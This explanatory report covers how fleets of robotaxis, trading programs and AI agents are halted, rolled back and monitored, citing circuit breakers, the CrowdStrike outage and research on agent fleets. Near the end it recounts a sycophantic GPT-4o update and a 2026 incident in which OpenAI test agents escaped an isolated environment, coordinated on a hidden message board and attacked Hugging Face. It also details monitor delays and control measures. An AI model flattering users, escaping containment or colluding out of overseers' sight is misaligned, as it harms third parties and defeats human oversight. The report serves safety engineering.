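- **A lost connection.** Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central systems was more likely than a fault in the driving software. An automated message in Lu's car also blamed a "network issue". 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, states as fact that the lost connection triggered a rule to stop on the spot, but gives no source.
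- **A deliberate command.** Carscoops repeats an unnamed source's claim that Baidu's engineers ordered the cars to stop and collect data. Nobody has confirmed it.

Each explanation calls for a different repair. If the connection failed, the cars need a fallback that works without it. If engineers stopped them by mistake, Baidu needs a check on commands that go to the whole fleet. In July, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause. FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not published the cause or its fixes, although passengers had been able to book its cars in some Wuhan suburbs since August.

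Whatever the cause, many cars stopped where a minimum standard like Smith's would not allow it. Lu's car left the main carriageway once the emergency system responded, so it could apparently still drive. If so, it could have pulled over much earlier with a fallback that let it do so without help. One passenger's account isn't enough to establish whether the same was true of the other cars.

The Chinese commentary also describes a draft national standard, completed in June 2026, that would address this weakness by requiring a car's own system to handle the situation when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. That would have helped in San Francisco too, where the cars' fallback was to wait for an answer.

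### When a software agent stops halfway

An AI agent that works through software has no lane to block, and stopping it can look like the safe choice. But many of its tasks change several systems in turn, and a stop between two changes can leave things worse than either finishing or never starting. Suppose an agent moves a customer to a later flight in four steps:

1. It holds a seat on the new flight, which the airline releases after 24 hours if nobody pays.
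2. It pays for the new ticket.
3. It cancels the old ticket, which the airline will not restore.
4. It changes the hotel booking to the new date.

If the agent stops after the first step, the hold expires harmlessly. If it stops after the second, the customer has paid for two flights. A refund would be a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one. After the third step, the agent can't undo what it has done, so it should finish. If it stops there, the customer will arrive a day after the hotel expected them.

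The order of the steps determines how much harm a stop can do. If the agent cancelled the old ticket first and then failed, the customer might have no flight. Designers should therefore put easily reversed steps first, then the irreversible one, then only steps that the agent can repeat until they succeed. If a person has to approve the hotel change, the agent should ask before it pays for the ticket, so that an unanswered request can't leave the trip half changed.

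To resume or reverse a task, software must know how far the agent got. A checkpoint is a saved record of the steps completed and the one due next. If the agent fails after paying but before recording the payment, it may pay twice when it restarts from the checkpoint. The usual protection is to give each payment a unique number, so that the airline recognises a repeated request and charges only once.

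Compensating actions rarely restore everything. An airline may keep a fee when a booking is cancelled, and people still remember an email after receiving a correction. Reversing a change can also cause further damage. Knight Capital's staff tried to fix their trading system by removing its new code, which made seven working servers run the faulty old function as well.

If an agent has stopped because its language model is behaving strangely, the same model should not decide how to undo the agent's actions. Ordinary software can read the checkpoint and apply a reversal that engineers wrote and tested in advance, much as a simple backup controller in a car takes over from a complex one.

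When many agents stop at once, even a brief vulnerable period in each task affects many customers. Suppose 1,000 agents are each working on a ten-minute task, and stopping during 30 seconds of it would leave a customer with two tickets or the wrong hotel date. If the tasks started at different times, about 5% of the agents are in that period at any moment, so stopping them all instantly would leave about 50 customers with wrong bookings. Staff would need almost 17 hours to fix these at 20 minutes each.

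A better instruction would be to start no new payments, but to finish or reverse any task that has passed that point. If the airline and the hotels are still responding, every agent can then stop safely within about 30 seconds. If the shared language model has failed, the checkpoint software has to finish or reverse the tasks instead. It should also add random delays (jitter) to the refunds and hotel changes, so they don't overload the booking systems and leave more tasks half finished.

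## When does halting the whole fleet help, and when is it too late?

A circuit breaker can slow or halt the whole fleet, while a fallback responds to trouble in a single machine. Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers the longest. US exchanges adopted them in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and crises have since triggered circuit breakers in several countries.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

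On the afternoon when US shares lost about $1 trillion, a fund manager was running a program to sell E-Minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought the first contracts and resold them, increasingly to one another. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If they resold each contract 11 times within a minute, each sale by the program would add 12 to the volume and lead it to sell 1.08 more contracts in the next minute, a loop gain above 1.

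Few buyers intended to hold the contracts they bought. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., while those adding to theirs bought about 50,000.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's Stop Logic software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. A wide gap between buying and selling prices triggered the pause, according to the educational institute IFM (2011). The software is meant to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders. These orders sell automatically when the price falls to a set level, which pushes the price towards the level of the next order. After the pause, buyers returned and the price began to rise.

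The pause worked by letting buyers come back, since the selling program kept running until 2:51, while the market was rising. The regulators' joint report, CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), concluded that a pause gives traders time to reconsider and programs time to reset.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with the rally, but it has an interest in saying so. Preliminary slides by staff of the SEC (2010) and its sister regulator also say the rebound began at the pause. The timing is strong evidence that the pause caused the rally, though we can't tell from one event whether bargain hunters would have arrived within the next few seconds anyway. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee that advised the regulators thought the pause had worked, but warned that five seconds could be too short after major news.

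The pause covered only the futures. Many individual shares kept falling after it, and some traded for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. A separate breaker for the whole stock market did not trigger, because it required the Dow Jones index to fall by 10% and it fell by only about 9%.

### Today's US thresholds, and China's in 2016

The US market-wide breaker now uses lower thresholds, measured from the previous day's S&P 500 close. China introduced a similar breaker for its CSI 300 index on 1 January 2016, but set its two thresholds much closer together.

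| | United States today | China, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| First halt, 15 minutes | 7% fall | 5% move |
| Second halt, 15 minutes | 13% fall | None |
| Market closes for the day | 20% fall | 7% move |

The two 15-minute halts in the United States apply only before 3:25 p.m., and each can happen once a day.

Individual US shares have their own limits. Two weeks after the 2010 crash, the SEC said it was working with exchanges to cap how far a share could move before trading in it paused. Under the current version, exchanges reject trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% either side. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Unlike the market-wide breaker, which responds after prices have fallen, the band blocks an extreme trade before it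 happens.

China's circuit breaker tripped on its first trading day, 4 January. When the market reopened after the 15-minute halt, it fell to the 7% threshold within minutes and closed for the day. On 7 January the same thing happened so quickly that shares traded for less than 15 minutes all day. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening, after four trading days.

The United States had also set its thresholds too close together. On 27 October 1997, they were falls in the Dow of 350 points (about 4.5%) and 550 points (about 7%). The first halt lasted half an hour, and the market reached the second threshold about 25 minutes after trading resumed. In March 2020, with today's wider spacing, the market triggered the 7% halt on four days but never reached the next threshold, at 13%.

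### Do traders rush to act before a halt?

A trader who may need cash today has a reason to sell before a halt makes selling impossible. If enough traders do so, their selling pushes the price towards the threshold, which economists call the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that a breaker could make the price more likely to reach the threshold. China's second threshold gave traders an especially strong reason to hurry, because reaching it would stop trading until the next day and it was only two percentage points away when the market reopened. The Chinese regulator blamed a magnet effect.

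Evidence is mixed on whether prices accelerate towards a trading limit as they near it, which is called the magnet effect. Goldstein and Kavajecz found that trading sped up before the New York halt of October 1997. Cho, Russell and colleagues found that share prices in Taiwan accelerated as they neared their upper daily limit, but had only weak evidence of this near the lower one. Abad and Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that hits its limit goes into a short auction instead of a long halt. A working group of US exchanges reported no significant magnet effect in March 2020, although the exchanges were judging their own rule.

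These studies all have difficulty separating the effect of a breaker from the effect of bad news, which can push a price towards a threshold and make people sell quickly even if no breaker exists. The Spanish result suggests that traders rush less when they expect to be able to trade again soon, but Spain and Taiwan differ in other ways too.

Hautsch and Horvath found that trading pauses in individual US shares helped traders settle on a price but were followed by higher volatility, so even a useful pause may not calm the market.

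Machines might rush to act before a halt if they gain by acting first. Purchasing agents with different owners might do this if they can predict when the halt will come, but one company's robotaxis don't compete with each other in this way.

### What a minute of delay costs

A halt takes effect only after someone or something has detected the problem, decided to act and got the command to the machines. If harm doubles every D seconds and these steps take d seconds, the harm grows during the delay by a factor of

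2^(d/D)

If the harm doubles every 10 seconds and the fleet takes 60 seconds to stop after the breaker trips, the harm doubles six times and ends up 64 times as large. To keep the harm below $1 million, the breaker therefore has to trip when it reaches about $15,600.

| Total delay | Growth during the delay | Trip level for a $1 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1.4 times | $707,000 |
| 10 seconds | 2 times | $500,000 |
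| 30 seconds | 8 times | $125,000 |
| 60 seconds | 64 times | $15,600 |
| 120 seconds | 4,096 times | $244 |

Suppose a problem doubles every 10 seconds and halting the fleet takes 60 seconds, with 20 to detect the problem, 30 for a person to decide and 10 for the command to reach the machines. The problem grows 64-fold before the fleet halts. Automating the decision so that it takes almost no time cuts that to eightfold. The doubling stops when the fleet runs out of money or machines, but six doublings may happen well before then.

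When harm grows steadily, each second of delay adds the same amount of harm. Knight Capital's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average over 45 minutes, so at any point in that period, halting a minute sooner would have avoided about $150 million of them.

The halt command may also fail to arrive. To guard against this, an operator can give each machine a permission that expires after 10 seconds unless a central server renews it. To halt the fleet, the server stops renewing the permissions. Even a machine that has lost its connection then stops within 10 seconds, but a network failure also halts every machine. This design may suit software agents, which can be built to stop between tasks, better than cars on a ring road.

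### False alarms

A lower threshold detects harm sooner but also trips more often when nothing is wrong. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give a formula for this trade-off. (Both work in the Federal Reserve system, but the views in the paper are their own.) If a monitor takes a reading every Δ seconds, the average time it needs to detect a change in behaviour is

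Δ × (½ + ln(1/α)/I)

Here α is the tolerated number of false alarms per reading, and I measures how much each reading reveals about the change. In their example, a trading program drifts towards a limit that it will reach in 20 seconds. With ten readings a second, I = 0.2 and α = 0.001, detection takes about 3.5 seconds. With one reading every 30 seconds and the same I and α, it takes more than 17 minutes, long after the program has reached its limit. Even if one reading were enough to reveal the change, the wait for it would average 15 seconds and exceed 20 seconds in a third of cases.

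However, an α of 0.001 is too high for most breakers, because at ten readings a second it produces a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. The table applies the formula to rarer false alarms and also shows how much a harm that doubles every 10 seconds grows.

| Average time between false alarms | Time to detect | Growth while detecting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 1.3 times |
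| 1 day | 6.9 seconds | 1.6 times |
| 1 year | 9.8 seconds | 2.0 times |

Making false alarms rarer adds surprisingly little delay to detection, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. But the formula assumes that the kind of change to look for is known in advance and that each reading provides new evidence. Ten readings that repeat the same error are worth little more than one.

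How many false alarms an operator can accept depends on how disruptive a halt is. If real emergencies come once a year and false alarms once a month, about 12 of every 13 halts are unnecessary. That may be acceptable for a ten-second pause in purchasing, but not for a halt that leaves 800 cars in the road.

### Halting part of a system

A partial halt disrupts less than a full one, so operators can use it on weaker evidence, but it can also push activity to the parts that are still running. According to the SEC slides, the New York Stock Exchange's own mechanism for slowing trading was acting increasingly often between 2:00 and 2:30 p.m. on the day of the 2010 crash. The other exchanges had no matching rule, so orders could go to them instead.

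Partial halts can also remove information that others need. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times. A fund's price should follow the prices of the shares it holds, but some of those shares were paused or had not yet started trading, so traders could not tell what many funds were worth. Some funds briefly sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

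A partial halt works better when it cuts the path along which harm spreads. Nagaraj and Lee apply a standard result about random networks to a fault that passes between agents. Suppose each affected agent passes it on to an average of β others. If β is above 1, the fault can reach a large share S of the fleet, given by

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

With β = 1.5, that share is about 58%. If the operator blocks 40% of the connections between agents, β falls to 0.9, and an outbreak that starts with one agent dies out after reaching an average of about ten agents. All agents can continue work that doesn't use the blocked connections. The calculation assumes a large fleet with random links. An attacker who infects many agents at once starts many outbreaks, and blocking connections doesn't help agents that already have the fault.

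### Restarting without a second surge

Work accumulates during a halt. Suppose a fleet sends a service 10,000 requests a minute and the service can handle 12,000. After a 15-minute halt, 150,000 requests are waiting. The service can clear only 2,000 of them a minute while keeping up with new requests, so it needs 75 minutes to catch up. If the agents send all the waiting requests at once, the service receives 15 times its normal load for a minute, which would trip any breaker set at ten times normal.

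US exchanges deal with this problem by reopening a paused share with an auction. They collect orders during the pause and look for a single price at which as many of them as possible can trade. If that price falls outside a set range, they wait another five minutes and widen the range.

A fleet operator can take the same approach by treating the waiting tasks as a queue to sort:

1. Confirm that the cause of the halt has gone, or isolate the machines that have it.
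2. Discard tasks that have expired, and make each agent check current prices and records before it acts on an old plan.
3. Restart a small part of the fleet and watch the measurement that tripped the breaker.
4. Release the rest in stages, with random delays inside each stage.

The next threshold must also leave room for an ordinary restart. China's left two percentage points.

### Tiered breakers for AI agents

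In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues proposed circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents trade. The breakers would monitor for signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast.

The response would come in tiers. At first, the system would raise transaction charges or impose rate limits on the fastest agents or on one part of the market. In the most serious cases, it would pause all non-essential activity. After a halt, overseers would analyze the problem, and full operation would resume once they had classified it and, if necessary, contained it. In an emergency where the agents' collective abilities were growing too fast, the proposal also calls for disabling risky functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves.

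Stopping an agent may not stop its work, because it may have passed tasks to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the system to track every delegated task so that overseers can interrupt those too. They also want to hide the details of monitoring from agents to keep them from gaming it. Hiding the thresholds that trigger a halt would make it harder for agents to rush to act before one, although they could learn the thresholds from past halts. Stock exchanges publish their thresholds, which helps traders plan but also lets them rush to trade before a halt.

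The tiers must be far enough apart for each to take effect before the next one starts. Suppose rate limits start when transactions reach twice the normal level and a full pause starts at ten times. If transactions double every 10 seconds, they reach the second threshold about 23 seconds after the first. A rate limit that takes 30 seconds to apply would take effect after the full pause had started.

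Tomašev and colleagues report no test of these breakers, and the evidence from stock markets applies only partly. A pause in share trading can attract buyers who had stepped back, but a pause among purchasing agents doesn't recover money they have already spent. The closest test is Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation of a purchasing fleet, in which a single-tier breaker worked well when it detected losses immediately but poorly when it detected them late. Neither study shows whether several tiers work better than one.

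A system-wide pause also needs participants who will obey it. The arrangements that Reid and colleagues describe include shared platforms, which can require agents to agree to obey a pause before letting them join, and encounters on the open internet, where there is no central authority to halt the agents.

### The argument that some harms are out of reach

Nagaraj and Lee argue that for one class of harm even a perfect breaker is too late. Their argument has three steps:

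1. Some harms become permanent at the moment an action commits, meaning the moment it takes effect. Examples are a payment that leaves an account, a trade that executes, and a command that deletes a company's live database. The paper treats this moment as having no duration.
2. Review and intervention during operation can't intercept such an action. How often it happens depends only on which actions the agents are able to take.
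3. If these actions occur at random at an average rate Λ, the chance of at least one during a time T is therefore 1 − e^(−ΛT), whatever policy the operator applies during that time.

Suppose that once every ten years, on average, a fleet would cause a harm that halting it cannot prevent. The chance of at least one such harm in a given year is 9.5%, and more monitors, faster readings or greater authority to intervene would not change that. If all the dangerous actions are equally likely, removing the agents' access to nine-tenths of them lowers the chance to 1%.

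The third step follows if the first two are true. The paper also reports a simulation in which the chance of catastrophe was the same under every policy, but the simulation drew the time of the catastrophe without regard to the policy, so it could not have shown a difference. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers are meant to illustrate the theory and are not estimates from real systems.

### Can review intercept the action?

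Many controls block an action before it commits. A broker's gateway can reject an order above a limit, and an exposure budget can block a purchase. These controls seem to contradict the second premise, but Nagaraj and Lee would class both as prevention because they change what the agent can do. They put settlement delays, confirmation steps and staged commits in the same class.

That makes the conclusion partly a matter of definition. If every control that intercepts the action counts as prevention, the remaining controls can't intercept it. The distinction still matters in practice, because a company can't make up for a missing gate by adding monitors that report payments after they have been sent.

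A gate can use information from the moment of operation. A gate that enforces an exposure budget may refuse an order because of what the rest of the fleet spent in the last minute, and a breaker can set the gate's limit to zero when it detects something unusual. Engineers must install the gate in advance, but decisions made during operation still affect the chance of permanent harm. A settlement delay gives those decisions time to take effect. If payments wait 60 seconds to settle and the system can detect and stop a bad one within ten seconds, most of the harm can be prevented.

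Nagaraj and Lee concede much of this. They write that if review can block the action with probability q, their bound on a single agent's worst losses shrinks to 1 − q times its original size, and the premise has to be defended separately for each system. In one of their simulations, review blocks some catastrophic actions, but even the strongest review left about a 0.00066 chance of permanent harm per session, or about 660 permanent harms a year at a million sessions a year. This result supports their advice to remove dangerous actions altogether, and it doesn't depend on the disputed premise.

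Their formula also gives the chance of at least one harm, whereas a halt mainly reduces the number of harms. Suppose a bad update makes a fleet send an average of 100 unrecoverable wrong payments an hour. If a breaker halts the fleet after one minute, the chance that at least one has already been sent is still 81%. But the expected number is 1.7, compared with 100 over a full hour.

### A risk that a larger fleet does not dilute

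Nagaraj and Lee make a further claim about fleets whose agents share a model. They assume that each agent has ordinary losses, independent of the others', and that a rare fault in the shared model hits every agent at once. Let p be the chance of that fault, M its cost per agent and μ the average ordinary loss. In a very large fleet, the average loss per agent in the worst 1% of years is

Mp/0.01 + μ

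provided that p is no more than 1%. The size of the fleet does not appear in the formula. If the fault has a 0.5% chance each year and costs $10,000 per agent, and ordinary losses average $100, the expected loss is $150 per agent but the average in the worst 1% of years is $5,100. Without the shared fault, a large fleet would lose about $100 per agent even in those years.

In the paper's illustrative simulation, this kind of worst-case measure is $2,245 for a single agent. It falls to $153 per agent in a fleet of 256 independent agents, but only to $782 when the 256 share a model. A larger fleet therefore still helps when the agents share a model, up to a point. The mathematics is sound and resembles the earlier result for correlated errors, but nobody has measured how likely a shared fault is or how much it would cost.

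The paper's remedy is to limit dependence on any single model. With the figures above, moving half the fleet to a second model halves the damage from each fault, if the second model is equally prone to faults but independent of the first. It also doubles the chance of a fault somewhere, so the average damage in the worst 1% of years stays at $5,100. With ten such models, it falls to about $1,200. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller.

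Agents on different models can also come to share a risk by responding to one another. If each agent adds half of the other agents' average loss to its own, for example by copying their trades, the fleet's average loss doubles. Nagaraj and Lee show that if agents follow one another more closely under stress, their losses can rise together even when they have no model or fault in common.

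## How are faults noticed before they spread through the whole fleet?

A software update can put the same fault into every machine in a fleet within minutes. To keep a bad update out of most of them, operators use staged release, which means giving new software to a small part of the fleet first and widening only if the results are good. A typical release has four steps:

1. Engineers test the software, and the company's own staff may use it for a while.
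2. The operator installs it on a small group of live machines, called the canary group after the birds that warned miners of poisonous gas.
3. The operator waits for a set period, known as bake time, and compares the group with machines that still run the old version.
4. If the results are good, the operator moves on to a larger group and waits again. If they are bad, it performs a rollback, which returns the machines to the old version.

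A rollback works only if the machines can still receive the old version and that version is safe. Knight Capital's rollback spread the fault to seven working servers. A rollback also does not reverse payments or trades the machines have already made.

### A file that crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, which watches customers' computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a small file describing new kinds of attack, and Windows computers that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the file had hit an estimated 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That is roughly 109,000 devices a minute. The disruption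 was severe despite the small share of machines affected, because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file required Falcon to check 21 pieces of data, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it read past the end of its data and crashed the computer. The mismatch had been in the program since February. The company's tests and four earlier files had not exposed it because they all accepted any value in the 21st position, so Falcon never read it. The software that checks each file before release was also written to expect 21 inputs, so it approved the file.

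CrowdStrike already staged new versions of the program itself. Its own staff received them first, then early adopters, then everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not stage the small files, although a data file can also crash a computer. It classed them as configuration data and designed them for responding quickly to new attacks.

Sending the files to 1,000 computers first would almost certainly have revealed this fault, because it struck soon after loading and needed no unusual conditions. The company has since begun releasing files to a canary group first, then to wider groups, with time to watch for faults between stages. Customers can also now choose when and where they receive the files. Those in later groups wait longer for protection against a new attack, but even a short wait helps catch faults as obvious as a crash.

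CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this protected only the computers that had not yet loaded it. Microsoft published instructions for repairing the others by hand and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the fault.

### The rule of three

If an update causes no failures in the first stage of a rollout, engineers can put an upper limit on its likely failure rate, though they can't conclude that it is safe. The statistical rule of three puts that limit at about 3/n, with 95% confidence, after n independent trials without a failure.

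If each trial has a chance p of failure, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This equals 0.05 when pn is ln 20, or about 3. So if the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

The table applies the rule to a fleet of 100,000 machines, with one trial per machine.

| Machines in a clean first stage | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this would cause in the whole fleet |
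|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |

The number in the last column depends only on the share of the fleet in the first stage. If that share is f and the stage has no failures, the whole fleet could still have 3/f failures, however big it is. For a 1% stage, that is 300. This may be acceptable if each failure is a phone app restarting, but not if it is a car stopping in traffic.

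A longer bake time adds trials, but they count in full only if they are independent. A thousand cars that drive through the same city on the same dry day are partly repeating one trial. If their failures have a correlation of 0.1, they count as only about ten independent trials, so the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 30%, not 0.3%.

### Faults that a small stage misses

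Some faults appear only in rare conditions. Suppose an update makes cars misjudge floods, and their city floods on one day in 200. A three-day first stage has only a 1.5% chance of including a flood, whether it has ten cars or a thousand. The stage would need to last about 600 days for a 95% chance. The operator can improve the odds by choosing cars in several cities with different weather, or by replaying recordings of past floods to the new software. CrowdStrike's four earlier files are an extreme case, because none of them tested the 21st input, however many computers loaded them.

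Other faults appear only when many machines have the update. In the earlier blackout example, 1,000 cars shared 70 remote staff, who could handle 46.7 requests a minute. Suppose an update makes cars ask for help at 15% of dark junctions instead of 5%. If 50 cars have the update, requests rise only from about 24 to 26 a minute, and nobody has to wait. The queue starts to grow once about 520 cars have the update.

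The operator could predict this overload from the first stage, where requests per car nearly triple. At that rate, 1,000 cars would make about 67 requests a minute, well above what the staff can handle. The same calculation works for any shared resource with a known capacity, such as kerb space or a database.

Updating a small share of the fleet first can easily miss faults that occur only when two updated machines meet. If 5% of cars have the update and cars meet at random, both cars have it in only 0.25% of meetings. A fault in how updated cars give way to each other would therefore be 400 times rarer at this stage than in the full fleet. To find it, the operator could update every car in one district. But those cars share the same weather, so the operator also needs a scattered group to test for rare conditions.

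### When the first stage measures the wrong thing

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

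Before the release, OpenAI compared the update with the old version in an A/B test on a small number of users, who seemed to like the update. But people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the fault itself may have improved the results. If so, testing more users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to set against the good ratings, and it released the update. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid new problems.

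OpenAI said it would now test for sycophancy and block releases over behaviour problems even when user ratings look good. CrowdStrike and OpenAI each investigated their own mistake, so outsiders can't fully check either account. The most damaging parts are the most credible, because neither company gained by admitting that it had skipped a stage or overruled its testers.

### What to watch in a live fleet

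Operators need to keep monitoring after a release is complete, because some faults get through every stage and others come from the weather, an attacker or another company's fleet. Alarms on individual machines are not enough, because they don't show whether a stopped car is a routine event or one of 50 that stopped within five minutes. The table lists four fleet-wide totals that can reveal trouble.

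| Quantity | What a sudden rise may mean |
|---|---|
| Machines stopped at the same time | A common trigger or a shared fault |
| Agents taking the same action | A common trigger, or agents copying one another |
| Requests waiting for staff or a service | Demand above capacity |
| Messages between agents | Unplanned coordination, or an error spreading |

Correlated actions are easier to detect in the fleet's total than by comparing machines in pairs. In a fleet of 1,000, a correlation of 0.01 between machines makes the variance of the total 11 times as large as it would be if they acted independently, but the same correlation would be almost impossible to see by comparing two machines.

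Queue length gives a late warning because a queue stays short until demand exceeds capacity. The rate of new requests, as a share of what the staff or service can handle, gives an earlier warning. Message volume is most useful where agents are supposed to work alone, because the normal count is zero and any message should be checked.

### The cumulative-sum test

Counts vary from minute to minute, so the operator needs a way to tell a real rise from ordinary variation. The cumulative-sum test keeps a running total of the excess:

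S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − μ − k)

Here x(t) is the number of events in period t, μ is the normal number, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total S starts at zero and can't fall below it. When S rises above a threshold h, the test raises an alarm.

Suppose a fleet normally has 5 events a period, and the number rises to 15. With k = 5 and a threshold of h = 20, each period adds 15 − 5 − 5 = 5 to the total. The alarm comes in the fifth period, when the total reaches 25 and first exceeds the threshold.

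An alarm that required more than 20 events in a single period would never have gone off. The cumulative test also doesn't raise an alarm over a brief spike. One period with 25 events adds 15 to the total, and the next three normal periods bring it back to zero.

The allowance k determines how small a lasting change the test can detect. Here the test mostly misses a rise to 10 or fewer, because the count is then no more than k above normal. A common choice for k is half the rise the operator wants to detect.

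A higher threshold h makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. The rate of false alarms also depends on how the events arrive. The table assumes one-minute periods and events that come in bunches of five, with one bunch a minute on average. It gives the delay for a count that jumps to 15 and stays there.

| Threshold h | Delay before a real alarm | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
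| 5 | 2 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 10 | 3 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 20 | 5 minutes | 32 hours |
| 40 | 9 minutes | About 200 days |

Raising the alarm threshold h from 20 to 40 delays detection by four minutes, but false alarms then occur about twice a year instead of on most days. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how fast the harm grows in those four minutes.

If the same number of events arrived independently and one at a time rather than in bunches, a threshold of 5 would cause a false alarm about every nine days instead of every 43 minutes. Events in a fleet often come in bunches, because one blocked junction can stop several cars. An operator that assumes events are independent will set the threshold too low, and its staff may learn to ignore the alarm.

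If software keeps recalculating μ, the normal count, from recent data, a slow rise in the count raises μ too, and the test may never raise an alarm. It is safer to set μ from a period when the fleet was known to be healthy, with separate values for rush hour and night.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that was meant to be isolated, and many were supposed to work alone. But they found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet.

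OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the two organisations counted about 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, where the agents had sent some 70,000 messages. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack, joining gradually.

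Two of the routes to collective failure seem to have combined here. Many agents met the same obstacle, since 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. The agents then passed plans and goals to one another in their messages.

The timeline comes mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the 27 June alert, and Forlini is the source for the 17 July contact.

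| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and finds cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity overloads an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | With the service rebuilt and testing under way again, the agents have a new message board |
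| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its own agents as the source |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI identified its agents as the source nine days after the first breach and almost eight weeks after the first sighting of the message board. It took this long partly because the warnings did not reach the right people. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

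Counting the messages might have helped. If the 70,000 messages were spread evenly over the week that METR and Redwood examined, the agents sent about seven a minute. With a normal count of zero, k = 1 and h = 20, a cumulative-sum test would have raised an alarm in the fourth minute. But nobody was counting, because the agents had improvised the board from a service meant for something else. OpenAI could easily have measured the load on that service, which rose until the service failed on 4 July.

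### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the attack. It now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in training or evaluation.

It also now requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule will interrupt some harmless work, and 30 minutes is still a long time when harm grows quickly.

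By November OpenAI had partly automated the decision. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that if a model in the research environment reaches the internet, the system now alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. A control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. The output of the most capable research models also stops if the control system becomes unavailable, much like a permission that expires unless a server renews it.

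OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through its new monitors. The monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring of the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack during its investigation, so the replay may have tested the system on the case that shaped it. A replay also can't show how often the monitors raise false alarms on an ordinary day, or whether staff would act on a real alarm.

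An incident in September was a fairer test because nobody knew about it in advance. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The response took minutes, compared with days in July, but one success does not establish how reliable the monitors are.

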